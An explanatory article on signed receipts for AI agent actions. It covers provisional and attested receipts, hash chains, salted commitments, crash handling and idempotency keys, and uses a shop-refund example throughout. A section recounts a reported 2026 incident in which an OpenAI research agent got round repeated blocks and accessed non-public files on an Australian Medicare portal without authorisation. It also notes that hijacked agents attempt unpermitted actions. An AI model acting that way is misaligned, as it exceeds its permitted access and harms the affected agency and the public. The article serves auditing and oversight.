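# Provisional and attested receipts for AI agent actions

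## Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It calls tools, such as a search engine, a company database or a bank's payment interface, reads the results and chooses its next call. A receipt is a signed record of one such action, or of one step in it. Since 2024, several projects have proposed receipts for agents so that someone who wasn't present can check later what an agent did. The two most important kinds are provisional and attested receipts. Before an action, the agent's side signs and stores a provisional receipt that states what is about to happen. An attested receipt has a signature from at least one party whose key the agent's side does not control. These names are not standard, and the projects use their own.

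Suppose a shop rents an agent from a software company to handle refunds, and the agent sends its refund orders to a bank. The software company is the operator because it runs the agent and its infrastructure. The shop is the owner because the agent acts on its behalf. The bank is the called service. A relying party is anyone who later has to decide whether to believe the record, such as the shop's auditor, a customer whose refund never arrived, or a court. One organisation can fill two of these roles. A bank that runs its own agent on its own accounts is both operator and owner, and a called service becomes a relying party when it needs to find out what an agent did to it.

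### Who writes the log

At present the operator usually writes the record of what an agent did. Monitoring products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect traces from inside the agent's own process and pass them to the owner. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that the code that misbehaves also writes the trace. If hostile text on a web page hijacks the agent, or a bug makes it malfunction, the trace is no longer reliable. The operator can also rewrite the traces before the owner sees them. Figuera designed a rival system, Sello, in which the called service signs the receipt. His claim that every commercial product on the market has this flaw therefore deserves some caution, but his objection doesn't depend on that claim.

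Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, makes the same complaint about ordinary central logging: a compromised or malicious operator can change or omit entries without anyone outside knowing. He adds that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has no auditing mechanism of its own. His text is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that an author submits in his own name to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such a draft expires after six months at most unless a new version replaces it. The IETF has not endorsed Farley's draft or most of the designs discussed below.

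Suppose the shop complains that it ordered a $40 refund and the agent paid out $400. The operator produces a log in which the shop's instruction reads $400. An honest operator would have this log if the shop had mistyped the amount, but a dishonest operator could produce the same log to cover up a software fault. Even a detailed log therefore gives an auditor almost no evidence about which of them caused the error.

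The log is still useful to engineers, who need it to find bugs, and it is good evidence when its contents count against the operator. It is weak only as evidence that the operator's side did nothing wrong, which is the point at issue in most disputes.

An operator can falsify a log by altering an entry, such as changing $40 to $400, by omitting one, such as a second refund to the same customer, or by inventing one, such as a warning to the shop that nobody sent. A check that catches one of these faults may miss the others. If an entry was altered, someone may have kept a copy or a fingerprint of the original. If an entry was omitted, there may be nothing to compare, and the reader has to learn from another source that it is missing. An invented entry can be flawless in form because the operator made it with the same software as the true ones, and only a party on the other end of the supposed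 action can contradict it.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 showed how much can depend on one company's records. In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from the national health insurance scheme. The called service was Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. OpenAI was the operator, and it was also the owner because its research team had set the task.

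Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said on 24 September that the agent met repeated blocks, found a way round them, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server (*Press conference*, 2026). He dated this to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, puts it at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

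OpenAI found the Medicare episode while reviewing its training incidents, after the news that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a US technology firm. Australia's own systems had not raised an alarm. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had written up the episode internally, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

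In the email, as Information Age quotes it, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The model had used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and it offered supporting evidence "as available", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Despite this detail, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that officials had no clear understanding of the agent's actions until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. The agency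 had known about the hole in its server for a week by then, but it relied on OpenAI for a proper account of what the agent had done through it.

Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The agent may therefore have just followed the page's directions, and the files found on the server may have been chart images that the portal produced at every request. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so readers could not test either version. The email and the vulnerability that Services Australia confirmed both suggest a real exploit, but a confirmed vulnerability does not establish which instructions the agent sent in June. To learn what those were, the public had to rely on OpenAI's description and whatever a forensic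 investigation, aided by the Australian Signals Directorate, might recover from the government's side.

None of this suggests that OpenAI doctored a record. It reported the incident itself, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it admits that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and apologises for the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is better to inform people early, "even with partial information". There is also no reason to think that receipts would have prevented the access, because a receipt records an action but does not block it.

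The case does show that one party, OpenAI, held many of the disputed facts. One is the date it discovered the access. TechRadar gives both July and mid-August, and the firmest evidence is an internal OpenAI write-up. OpenAI could also choose whether to disclose anything. It and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying the victim of such a breach was at their own discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

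### Hashes, signatures and chains

Receipts try to shift some of those facts out of the operator's hands, and they do it with a few standard pieces of cryptography.

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, and the same data always produces the same string. Figuera and Farley both use SHA-256, which produces 64 characters in hexadecimal. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No one knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who has kept only a file's hash can later check whether a file is identical to the original. The hash can't be used to tell who wrote the file, because anyone can compute it.

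A digital signature identifies who signed a record. The signer generates two linked keys, keeping the private key secret to make signatures and sharing the public key so others can check them. If the refund operator signs the text "refund 40 to order 7", anyone with the operator's public key can confirm the signature. If someone then changes 40 to 400, the check fails, and they cannot make a new signature that passes without the private key. Farley requires every implementation to support Ed25519, a signature method that produces 64-byte signatures.

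A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. Their content, including the date, may still be false. The checker also has to get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger can put his own public key in a forged receipt and the signature will still verify. Farley adds that if a receipt contains a supporting signature from a second party, the reader must establish by other means that this party is outside the signer's control. Two different keys are not enough, since one operator can own both.

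Signatures cover bytes, and this causes an awkward practical problem. Most receipts are in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and JSON allows many spellings of the same content. These two lines mean the same thing to any program that reads them:

`{"amount":40,"order":7}`

`{"order": 7, "amount": 40}`

The two lines above differ in their bytes, so their hashes differ, and a signature made over the first fails on the second. This can happen without an attacker. If a database stores the receipt and writes it out again with the fields in another order, the signature fails just as it would after tampering. The usual fix is canonical JSON, a single agreed format that both signer and checker convert the receipt into before they do anything else. The scheme in RFC 8785, which Farley adopts, removes optional spaces, sorts the named fields and fixes how to write numbers and text. It converts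 both lines above into the first.

Canonical JSON does not remove every difference between records that mean the same thing. It keeps lists in their original order because order can carry meaning, so Farley tells implementers to sort an action's list of required permissions before hashing it. It also treats an empty field and an absent field as different content. The first receipt in one of Farley's chains has no predecessor, so it must leave out the field for the predecessor's hash. A programmer who writes "null" there instead gets different bytes and a different signature.

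That field is what makes a hash chain. Each record contains the hash of the record before it. Here are three records from the refund agent, with invented hashes cut to four characters, before and after somebody edits the middle one:

| Record | Action | Predecessor's hash, stored in the record | Record's own hash | Own hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 7 | none | 4e1a | 4e1a |
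| 2 | Refund 40, edited to 400 | 4e1a | 9c03 | b77d |
| 3 | Email the customer | 9c03 | 51f8 | 51f8 |

After the edit, record 2 hashes to b77d, but record 3 still contains 9c03. Anyone who recomputes the hashes sees the break and knows where it is. Deleting record 2 outright would also leave a visible break, because record 3 would refer to something that no longer exists. (Cutting records off the end leaves no break at all.)

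If the operator itself edits record 2, it can compute the new hash, write b77d into record 3 and sign both records again with its own key. Every check then passes. Only an outsider who kept a copy of the old record 3, or just its hash, can show that another version existed. It is even easier for the operator to invent a record, by adding a fourth one, properly hashed, signed and linked, for a call that never took place. Hashes and signatures therefore protect a record well against strangers, but rather poorly against the party that holds the key, until someone else keeps a hash or adds a signature.

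### The sequence in outline

The full scheme, which does not come from any single project discussed here, brings in those other parties at fixed points. The order is as follows.

1. Record: the agent, or the operator's software around it, signs a provisional receipt that states the intended action, and stores it.
2. Act: the agent makes the call to the service.
3. Complete: the operator's side signs an outcome receipt with the result and the hash of the provisional receipt. Fixing a claim by its hash first and supplying the evidence afterwards is the pattern known here as commit-then-prove.
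4. Notarise: a notary, meaning an independent party with its own key, signs a statement about the receipt that it is in a position to make. The receipt is now an attested receipt.
5. Anchor: one of the parties enters the receipt, or a hash that covers it, in a record that the operator cannot rewrite. This can be a transparency log such as Sigstore Rekor, a public append-only record that uses a tree of hashes to expose later changes.
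6. Check: the relying party recomputes the hashes, verifies each signature with a public key obtained separately, and confirms that the entry is in the log.

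## The provisional receipt: recording an action before it happens

When the shop's agent decides to refund $40 on order 7, the operator's software can write out the refund order, hash it, sign a short record that contains the hash, and save that record before it sends anything to the bank. The saved record is a provisional receipt. It records only an intention, because the refund has not happened when the operator signs it and may never happen.

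*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes the nearest published equivalent to a provisional receipt, a signed record called a Permit. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF framework for logging signed statements and getting proof that they are in the log. A Permit contains a hash of the request that the agent's side is about to send, along with the decision to allow, deny or challenge it. The issuer signs the Permit before the request goes out.

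### The fields and their purpose

The table combines fields from several Internet-Drafts. The values are invented and the hashes cut short.

| Field | Example | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | refund-agent-3 | Shows which of the operator's agents was acting |
| Key identifier | operator-key-2 | Tells the checker which public key to fetch |
| Action hash | 7be0 | Fixes the exact refund order |
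| Policy hash | c41d | Fixes the version of the rules in force |
| Nonce | a random 128-bit number | Separates two identical refunds and exposes a reused receipt |
| Expiry | 14:15 on 3 June | Prevents the use of an old receipt for a new action |
| Sequence number | 214 | Makes a gap in the records visible |
| Previous hash | 90aa | Ties this receipt to number 213 |

The agent and the key need separate identifiers because the agent often holds no key. Figuera describes a product from the firm Attested Intelligence in which a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, signs a receipt for every call. This is sensible because a hijacked agent with its own key could sign anything, but it means the agent identifier is only the operator's claim about which agent was acting. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) likewise treats an agent's identity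 in a receipt as a "claim, not proof".

The designer of an action hash has to decide what counts as the action. Schrock hashes the type of action, the system it affects, its parameters, the agent that proposed it, the policy and the time of the request. Munoz hashes the body of the request, but first removes details that vary between attempts, such as timestamps and tracking numbers, so that a retry gives the same hash. Munoz also removes passwords and access keys, because an attacker could otherwise guess them and check the guesses against an old hash.

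A policy is the set of rules that the operator's software applies to each call, such as "no refund above $100 without a manager". If the operator raises that limit to $500 on Tuesday and someone questions a $400 refund from Monday, the policy hash shows which version the operator claimed to be applying. Farley hashes each policy file separately and then hashes the list of results. If he joined the files first, two files containing "ab" and "c" would give the same hash as two containing "a" and "bc". He also describes how an operator can publish the files, since outsiders need them to recompute the hash and confirm which rules it refers to.

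A nonce is a random number used only once. Schrock requires at least 128 random bits and forbids accepting a nonce again once its authorisation has been used, refused or allowed to expire. Farley's format has no nonce, but he lets implementers add one. He recommends that, by default, a receipt presented as permission for a current action be rejected after 24 hours. On that rule alone, a copied receipt could stay usable for most of a day. The example in Schrock's draft expires after 15 minutes.

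An auditor who has receipts 211 and 214 knows from the sequence numbers that two are missing. If the operator then produces 212 and 213, the auditor can use the previous hashes to check whether they are the ones that 214 was built on. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) puts both fields in every log entry. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) goes further and makes an intact hash chain, correct time order and a complete sequence part of the log's rules for registering records. Farley's receipts have no sequence number, but the previous hash covers the whole of the earlier receipt, including its signature, so an auditor can see if an operator has signed an old receipt again with a new key.

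### What the signature proves

A valid signature on a provisional receipt proves only that someone with the private key made this claim, not that the action ran. The operator's software may have crashed a moment later, the bank may have been offline, or the operator may have signed the receipt without intending to carry out the action.

A signed provisional receipt also doesn't prove that it was written before the action. Suppose the agent pays a refund at 14:05 and the operator discovers a mistake at 14:20. At 14:30 the operator can write a "provisional" receipt for the refund it wishes it had ordered, date it 14:04 and sign it. The signature will still verify despite the false date. To prove that the receipt came first, the operator must anchor it, which means sending the receipt or its hash, before the action, to a party the operator doesn't control.

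IETF's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, makes similarly limited claims about signed receipts in general. It describes its receipts as tamper-evident records from an identified issuer, and states that they do not prove that the agent was correct, safe or wise, or that the recorded inputs were true or complete.

Even if a provisional receipt is stored only on the operator's disk, engineers can use it to find actions that started and never finished. A provisional receipt helps outsiders only if the operator has to hand over the receipt, or a hash of it, before anyone knows how the action will turn out. Doing so commits the operator to one account of what it meant to do.

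### Commitments and salts

An operator may not want to hand over the contents of a payment order to an outsider, so it can hand over a hash and reveal the order later if there is a dispute. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A good commitment has two properties:

- It is binding if the operator cannot later produce a different order that matches the same hash.
- It is hiding if someone who has only the hash cannot work out the order.

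SHA-256 is binding for practical purposes, but it is not hiding, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. People often assume it is hiding because the output looks like random characters.

A commitment can be binding and still fail to hide a payment's details if an outsider can guess them. A payment of between 1 and 10,000 euros has 999,901 possible amounts in cents. An outsider who knows everything else in the order, such as the payee and the order number, can hash the order with each amount until a hash matches the one in the receipt. An ordinary laptop can do this in a second or so. If the order number is also unknown but there are only 10,000 candidates, there are about ten billion combinations, which a modern graphics card can try in well under a minute.

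The remedy is a salt, a random value that the operator mixes in with the amount and keeps secret:

`commitment = SHA-256(salt, amount)`

The outsider now has to guess the salt as well. A random 16-byte salt has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so trying them all for a single amount would take about 10^19 years at a trillion guesses a second. To open the commitment, the operator gives the auditor the amount and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

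The nonce is also a random number, but it can't serve this purpose. Anyone can read it in the receipt, so the outsider can include it in each guess.

Farley requires a salt of at least 16 bytes in his optional commitment mode and recommends 32. Each field gets its own salt. If the amount and the payee shared one, revealing the amount to an auditor would also give the auditor what it needs to guess the payee. Farley hashes each field's name along with its value and salt so that nobody can pass off a commitment to one field as a commitment to another. He then combines the field hashes into a single hash in the receipt, in a way that lets the operator open one field without opening the others.

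Outside this mode, his format has a weaker option, `payload_digest`, for data too large to put in a receipt. It records an ordinary hash, the size of the data in bytes and, optionally, the first 256 characters. This is reasonable for a long document but reveals too much about a payment order, because the hash has no salt, the size shows how many digits the amount has, and the preview might contain the entire order. Munoz's request hash has a milder version of this problem, because the procedure removes the passwords but leaves the amount.

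Salts also have drawbacks. The called service needs the salt to compare the order it received with the commitment, so Schrock allows salted values only where the service can recompute them. The operator also has to store every salt for as long as someone may need to open the commitment. If it loses the salt, or claims to have lost it, an auditor can see that a commitment exists but has no practical way to check what the operator committed to.

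### Decisions, delegations and approvals

Three other kinds of signed record come before an action and are easy to confuse with a provisional receipt. Suppose the shop authorises the agent to issue refunds during June, the operator's software checks a particular refund against the rules, a manager approves it, and the software prepares to send it. Each step can leave a signed record.

The record of the check is a policy decision. In Farley's format, the software that evaluates the rules signs the tool's name, the verdict (allow, deny, limit the rate or require approval) and usually a hash of the policy. In a section titled "Decisions Are Not Executions", Farley warns that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance". He writes that reviewers mistakenly conclude that an action happened because the rules permitted it, or that the software blocked an action because they can find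 no record of its execution. An agent with permission may drop the plan, and an action may run without leaving an execution record. Farley therefore uses a separate receipt, created after the tool returns, to link the decision to the observed result.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) takes the opposite approach and puts the action, the decision, any approval and the outcome in one receipt with one signature. An auditor then has only one record to find. But because the signature covers the outcome, if the action runs, nobody can sign the receipt until the action is over. A design like this needs an additional, earlier record to fix the operator's intention in advance.

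The shop's authorisation for June is a delegation. Nelson's protocol covers this step. The user, here the shop's owner, signs with their own key. The signed text lists permitted and forbidden actions, absolute prohibitions that the operator can't override, a time window, and a hash of the instructions that the operator proposes to give the agent. If the operator later changes those instructions, the hash no longer matches and the agent must refuse to act, which protects the shop against hidden changes. But the shop signs before anyone knows about order 7, and the same delegation may well cover both a $40 refund and a $400 one.

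The manager's approval does concern a single refund. In Schrock's EMILIA Protocol, a named approver signs the hash of a record that includes the action hash, the policy hash, a nonce and an expiry time. The recommended kind of key stays on the approver's device, which signs only after a fingerprint or PIN check. The agent that proposed an action cannot approve it. Large payments can require approval from several people, and the draft gives the example of a $2.4 million wire transfer that needs two.

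The worst danger Schrock identifies is that the screen displays one payment while the device signs the hash of another, which mathematics cannot rule out. The signature also identifies only a registered key, so whoever maintains the register must establish who holds that key. Even a perfect approval does not show what happened next, so Schrock suggests pairing it with a receipt from the called service.

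| Record | Who signs | What the signature fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation (Nelson) | The owner | Permitted and forbidden actions, time window, operator's instructions | Which actions the agent will take |
| Policy decision (Farley) | The software that applies the rules | Tool, verdict and, usually, policy version | Whether the agent went ahead |
| Approval (Schrock) | A named person | One exact action, for a limited time | Whether the action took place |
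| Provisional receipt | The operator's side | One exact action that it is about to attempt | Whether it made the attempt, and the result |

One document can fill more than one of these roles. Munoz's Permit is a policy decision, and when its verdict is "allow" it is also a provisional receipt, because it fixes the exact request as well as the verdict. Who signed a document matters more than what it is called. An approval that a manager signs on her own device is evidence for or against the operator, but an entry reading "approved by manager" in a record that only the operator signed is just the operator's claim.

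### Two meanings of "provisional"

A receipt can also be provisional because its inclusion in a public log is pending. The operator may have received a promise that the receipt will be included, but not yet proof that it has been. This status is independent of whether the action has happened. An operator might sign a receipt, make the refund at once and send the day's receipts to the log at midnight, in which case the refund is complete before its receipt is logged. If the operator instead waits for proof of inclusion before contacting the bank, the receipt is logged before the refund begins.

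Nelson requires the second order of events for delegations, so the agent may not act until the log has confirmed the delegation's entry. The shop signs one delegation for many refunds, so it waits once. For an action outside the delegation, the user can sign an extra receipt covering only that action, which must also be in the log before the agent proceeds. Applying the rule to every provisional receipt would delay every call, which is tolerable for a wire transfer but probably not for an agent that makes hundreds of database queries.

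Here "provisional" always means that the action has not yet happened. A receipt that is waiting for a log's proof is called "pending in the log".

### Refusals, changed orders and sub-agents

Suppose the agent attempts a $5,000 refund that the policy forbids. If the operator's software signs provisional receipts only after the policy check, this refund never gets one. If the software signs before the check, the refund gets a provisional receipt, and the outcome receipt then records the refusal.

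*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) requires a system to record each attempt before any safety check begins, though it covers requests to generate text or images rather than tool calls. Every attempt must then have exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated result or an error. An auditor can check this by counting. If a log contains 1,000 attempts and 997 outcomes, three requests are either still running or missing their outcomes. Kamimura acknowledges that the count can't reveal a request the system never logged, and that the totals still agree if somebody removes an attempt together with its outcome.

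Refusals are worth recording. Nelson requires a log entry for every denied call, because an agent controlled by hostile text tends to try unfamiliar kinds of action that it lacks permission for. Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, distinguishes executed, blocked, denied, errored and timed-out actions. Farley also records whether the policy stopped the agent or the agent itself declined. To capture refusals, signing the receipt before the permission check therefore seems better, provided that the receipt is worded as something the agent is seeking to do, not something it already has permission to do.

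An order may also change after the operator has signed the receipt. Suppose the receipt contains the hash of a $40 refund, and a bug or an attacker changes the amount to $400 before the order reaches the bank. The $400 refund is a different action with a different hash, so the provisional receipt doesn't cover it. To handle this, Munoz adds a second signed record, made after the request goes out, that contains a hash of the request as sent. The checker compares the two hashes, and a mismatch means the recorded order and the recorded request differ.

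In Munoz's reference implementation, however, the software copies the second hash from the first instead of computing it from the bytes it sent, so the two match in any consistent set of records, whatever the bank received. The software also has a separate check that rejects a changed request before sending it, but an outsider has to trust that the operator ran it. Schrock's strongest arrangement is better here because the bank itself checks the approval against the order it received and refuses to pay if they differ.

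Even an honest comparison can miss a change in the details that Munoz removes before hashing. One of these is the idempotency key, a label that lets a bank recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. If the agent resends a refund request with a new key, the bank may treat it as a new refund, but the request hash stays the same. The operator needs a separate receipt with its own nonce for each intended payment, and some way to tie the key to that receipt.

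Sub-agents also complicate provisional receipts. A main agent may split 200 refunds among five sub-agents. If it doesn't yet know the exact orders, it can't sign a provisional receipt for the whole job at the start. Its instruction to each sub-agent is a delegation, and the operator's side should sign a provisional receipt for each refund before a sub-agent sends it, with a reference to that delegation.

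In Nelson's protocol, a helper's permissions must be strictly narrower than those of the agent that appointed it, and the recommended limit is three levels of delegation. Munoz lets the permissions be equal or narrower, and requires each child Permit to identify its parent and the method for comparing the two. Both rules compare one helper with the agent that appointed it, so they don't limit what several helpers can do together. For example, if the main agent may refund 10,000 euros in total and gives each of five helpers a limit of 4,000, every helper has a narrower permission than the main agent, but together they can pay out 20,000. To catch this, someone has to collect all five helpers' receipts and add up the amounts.

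## From provisional to completed: the commit-then-prove sequence

A provisional receipt leaves the result open, and the operator settles it later with an outcome receipt. For a refund through a bank's interface, the full sequence runs like this:

1. The operator's software writes out the exact refund order and hashes it.
2. The software signs a provisional receipt with that hash, a nonce and an expiry time, and saves the receipt to disk. If outsiders will need proof that the receipt came first, the operator also sends one of them its hash now.
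3. After the disk has confirmed the save, the software sends the order to the bank, with an idempotency key, so that the bank can recognise a repeat.
4. The software waits for the bank's reply, up to a fixed time limit.
5. If a reply arrives, the software signs and saves an outcome receipt with the result, a hash of the reply and the hash of the provisional receipt. If the limit passes first, it signs and saves one with the result "unknown".
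6. To settle an unknown result, the software asks the bank what happened, or sends the same order again with the same key. It then signs a further outcome receipt with the answer.
7. The operator sends the last outcome receipt to a notary, whose signature makes it an attested receipt.

If the provisional receipt expires before step 3, the software drops the order and signs an outcome receipt with the result "expired". A refund can therefore be in these states:

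| State | Meaning | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | The operator has stated the refund it intends, with no result yet | Provisional receipt alone |
| Succeeded | The bank replied that it had made the refund | Outcome receipt with a hash of the reply |
| Failed | The bank rejected the order, or the operator's rules stopped it | Outcome receipt with the reason |
| Expired | Time ran out and the software never sent the order | Outcome receipt that says so |
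| Unknown | The software sent the order, or may have, and has no reply | Outcome receipt marked "unknown" |
| Attested | A notary has signed a statement about the outcome receipt | The notary's signature |

"Attested" is added to another state, because a notary can sign a statement about a failed refund as well as a successful one. The software should sign "expired" only if it can establish that it never sent the order, because the bank may still have paid even if the expiry time has passed and there is no outcome receipt.

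Recording an outcome as "succeeded" can also mislead, because an action may fail after success is reported. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) describes an industrial control system that changes a machine's setting. The party in charge gets a success message when the command goes out, but the service that needed the new setting then fails to restart. Similarly, a bank may accept a refund in the morning and find in the afternoon that the customer's account no longer exists. The outcome receipt should therefore record the bank's actual answer, such as "accepted", and a later rejection needs its own outcome receipt.

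### A refund of 4,200 euros

Suppose the shop's agent refunds a business customer 4,200 euros for a returned machine, and the bank's reply gets lost. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters.

| Time | Event | State | New record | Hashes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The software signs and saves a provisional receipt that expires at 10:15 | Provisional | 6d2f | a17c (the refund order) |
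| 10:00:01 | The software sends the order | Provisional | none | |
| 10:00:31 | The 30-second limit passes | Unknown | b3d0 | 6d2f |
| 10:04:10 | The bank answers a query: it paid at 10:00:02 | Succeeded | e8b1 | 6d2f, b3d0 |
| 10:06:00 | The notary signs its statement | Attested | 37c5 | e8b1 |

If the bank's reply had arrived at 10:00:03, the software would have signed a "succeeded" receipt at once. It would have signed a "failed" receipt if the bank had rejected the order, or an "expired" one if a queue had held the order until 10:15. Each of these would also contain 6d2f, so a checker can always tell which intention a result belongs to.

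An auditor who starts from the notary's statement can follow the hashes back to the original order. The links run only in that direction because the outcome receipt did not exist at 10:00:00, so nobody could compute its hash. Someone who holds only the provisional receipt has to ask for the outcome or search for a record that contains 6d2f.

Once the operator knows the result, it signs a second receipt instead of changing the first one's state from "provisional" to "succeeded". This preserves both what it claimed before it knew the result and what it claimed afterwards. If it edited the first receipt, it would have to sign it again, and a receipt signed at 10:04 is no evidence of what the operator intended at 10:00.

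### Saving before acting

The software must save the provisional receipt before it sends the order. This rule comes from write-ahead logging, which database engineers have used since the 1970s. Suppose a database moves 100 euros from one account to another. It has to change two balances, and if the power fails between the two changes, 100 euros disappear. The database therefore writes a description of both changes to a log and forces the log to disk before it changes the stored balances. After a power cut, it reads the log, finishes the transfers that the log shows as complete and reverses the others.

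An agent's operator can log an action before taking it, as a database does, but cannot repair an interrupted action the same way. The database controls both its log and its balances, whereas the refund is in the bank's systems, so the operator's software cannot finish or reverse it by reading its own records. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on running agents across several machines, likewise notes that a journal cannot show whether an outside operation took effect if nobody recorded the result.

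A saved record can still be lost. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that runs around an agent's model, has that software log every call with side effects before the tool starts. In that paper, "written" means the program has handed the data to the operating system, which may not have moved it to the disk yet. The entry survives if the agent's program crashes, but a power cut can still erase it. It's worth waiting for the disk when the call is a 4,200-euro refund, but probably not when it's a search of the shop's own catalogue.

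### Stopping the refund at each point

Now suppose that the power fails on the operator's server at some moment during the refund. This is what the engineers find when it comes back:

| When the power fails | Records on disk | What happened at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before the save of the provisional receipt | none | No refund |
| After that save, before the call | 6d2f | No refund |
| After the call, before the reply | 6d2f | A refund, a rejection or nothing |
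| After the reply, before the save of the outcome receipt | 6d2f | A refund or a rejection |
| After the outcome receipt's save, before notarisation | 6d2f and the outcome receipt | Whatever the bank's reply said |

If the disk holds no record, the engineers can conclude that no order went out, provided that their software follows the rule. An outsider cannot conclude this, because the operator may have deleted the receipt or sent the order by another route. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), an Internet-Draft for a receipt format, forbids treating a missing receipt as proof that an action did not happen.

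If the disk holds only 6d2f, nobody can tell from the records whether the customer has the money. The software may never have sent the order, the network may have lost it, or the bank may have paid and the network may have lost the reply. *Agent libOS* (2026), an operating system design for agents, therefore has a rule that a missing response, a timeout or the death of a process is never evidence that an action did not take place. An action may keep running even after the operator's own timeout. In tests reported in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a command kept running after a user pressed Stop and after a time limit expired, although it died with the agent's engine in three out of three runs.

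The operator can narrow the gap with one more record. *PACE* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do with their tools, writes an entry labelled DISPATCH just before each send. If the entry is missing after a crash, nothing went out and the software can cancel the attempt. If the entry is there without a receipt, the result is unknown, because the crash may have come between the write and the send. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, keeps more detailed records but still lists five intervals in which a crash leaves the result unknown or unsaved. These were found by reading the code, without crash experiments. More records shorten the uncertain interval, but no record on the operator's disk can eliminate it, because writing to a disk and paying a customer are separate events on separate machines.

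Until someone settles the result, the software should assume the money was spent. *KedgeFlow* does not restore an agent's allowance after an unknown result. An agent with 10,000 euros to spend would have 5,800 left after our refund, whether or not the bank paid. In *PACE*, the agent must reread the affected data before any later step can use it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* gives the model a stand-in result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". According to the paper, this text also appears after a crash for calls that never started, but that errs on the side of caution.

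If the software crashes after saving the outcome receipt, the operator still knows the result and has lost only time. The software can send the receipt to the notary after it restarts. Until it does, an outsider can't tell whether the receipt is merely delayed or the operator is hiding an unwelcome result.

### Asking the bank

The operator can find out whether the bank paid by resending the order with the same idempotency key or by querying the bank.

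Sending the order again is safe only if the bank honours the key. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, are writing a standard for such keys. Unlike the individual drafts on agent receipts, theirs belongs to an IETF working group, and it lists PayPal, the bank BBVA and the UK's Open Banking interface among those that already use the idea. Under its rules, a resent refund order has one of four results:

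- If the bank has never seen the key, it processes the order now.
- If it has finished the order, it gives an answer consistent with the finished refund and does not pay again.
- If it is still working on the order, it returns an error (code 409), and the sender can try again later.
- If the key is the same but the order differs, say 4,300 euros for 4,200, it returns another error (code 422).

*Nexus* tested this in a crash. An agent ran a six-stage job in which each stage added a row to an outside service, and the experimenters killed the agent just after the service had saved the third row but before the agent could record it. Without a journal, the restarted agent repeated earlier stages. With a cautious journal, it stopped at the third stage, whose result it did not know, and the service kept exactly three rows until a person or program ordered a retry. The retry took place after at least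 30 seconds and could have added a duplicate row. When the service also recognised repeated keys, it returned the existing receipt and added no row.

Under Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company's rules for its older interface, a key can expire after 24 hours, and a request that reuses it then counts as new. Lead Bank keeps keys valid for 48 hours. If the operator's server fails on Friday at 16:00 and the staff restart it on Monday at 9:00, 65 hours have passed, and a resent order could pay the customer twice with either company. Stripe's older interface also stores server errors, so if the first attempt ended in one, each retry with the same key returns that error. The staff must then establish that no money moved before they try again under a new key.

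A query is safer when the key may have expired, or when the operator no longer wants the refund to go through. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives a rule for each crash point. If the crash came before the request went out, the software retries with the same key. If the outside provider may already have created something, the software queries the provider by that key and quarantines whatever it finds.

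A truthful reply to a query can also mislead. Suppose the order is stuck in the network when the bank replies at 10:04 that it has no such refund. The order may still arrive at 10:05. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) makes the general point that a missing response or receipt cannot prove that a transaction in progress will not go through. The operator should therefore sign "failed" only when the bank can also rule out a late payment, for example because it rejects orders that arrive after their expiry time.

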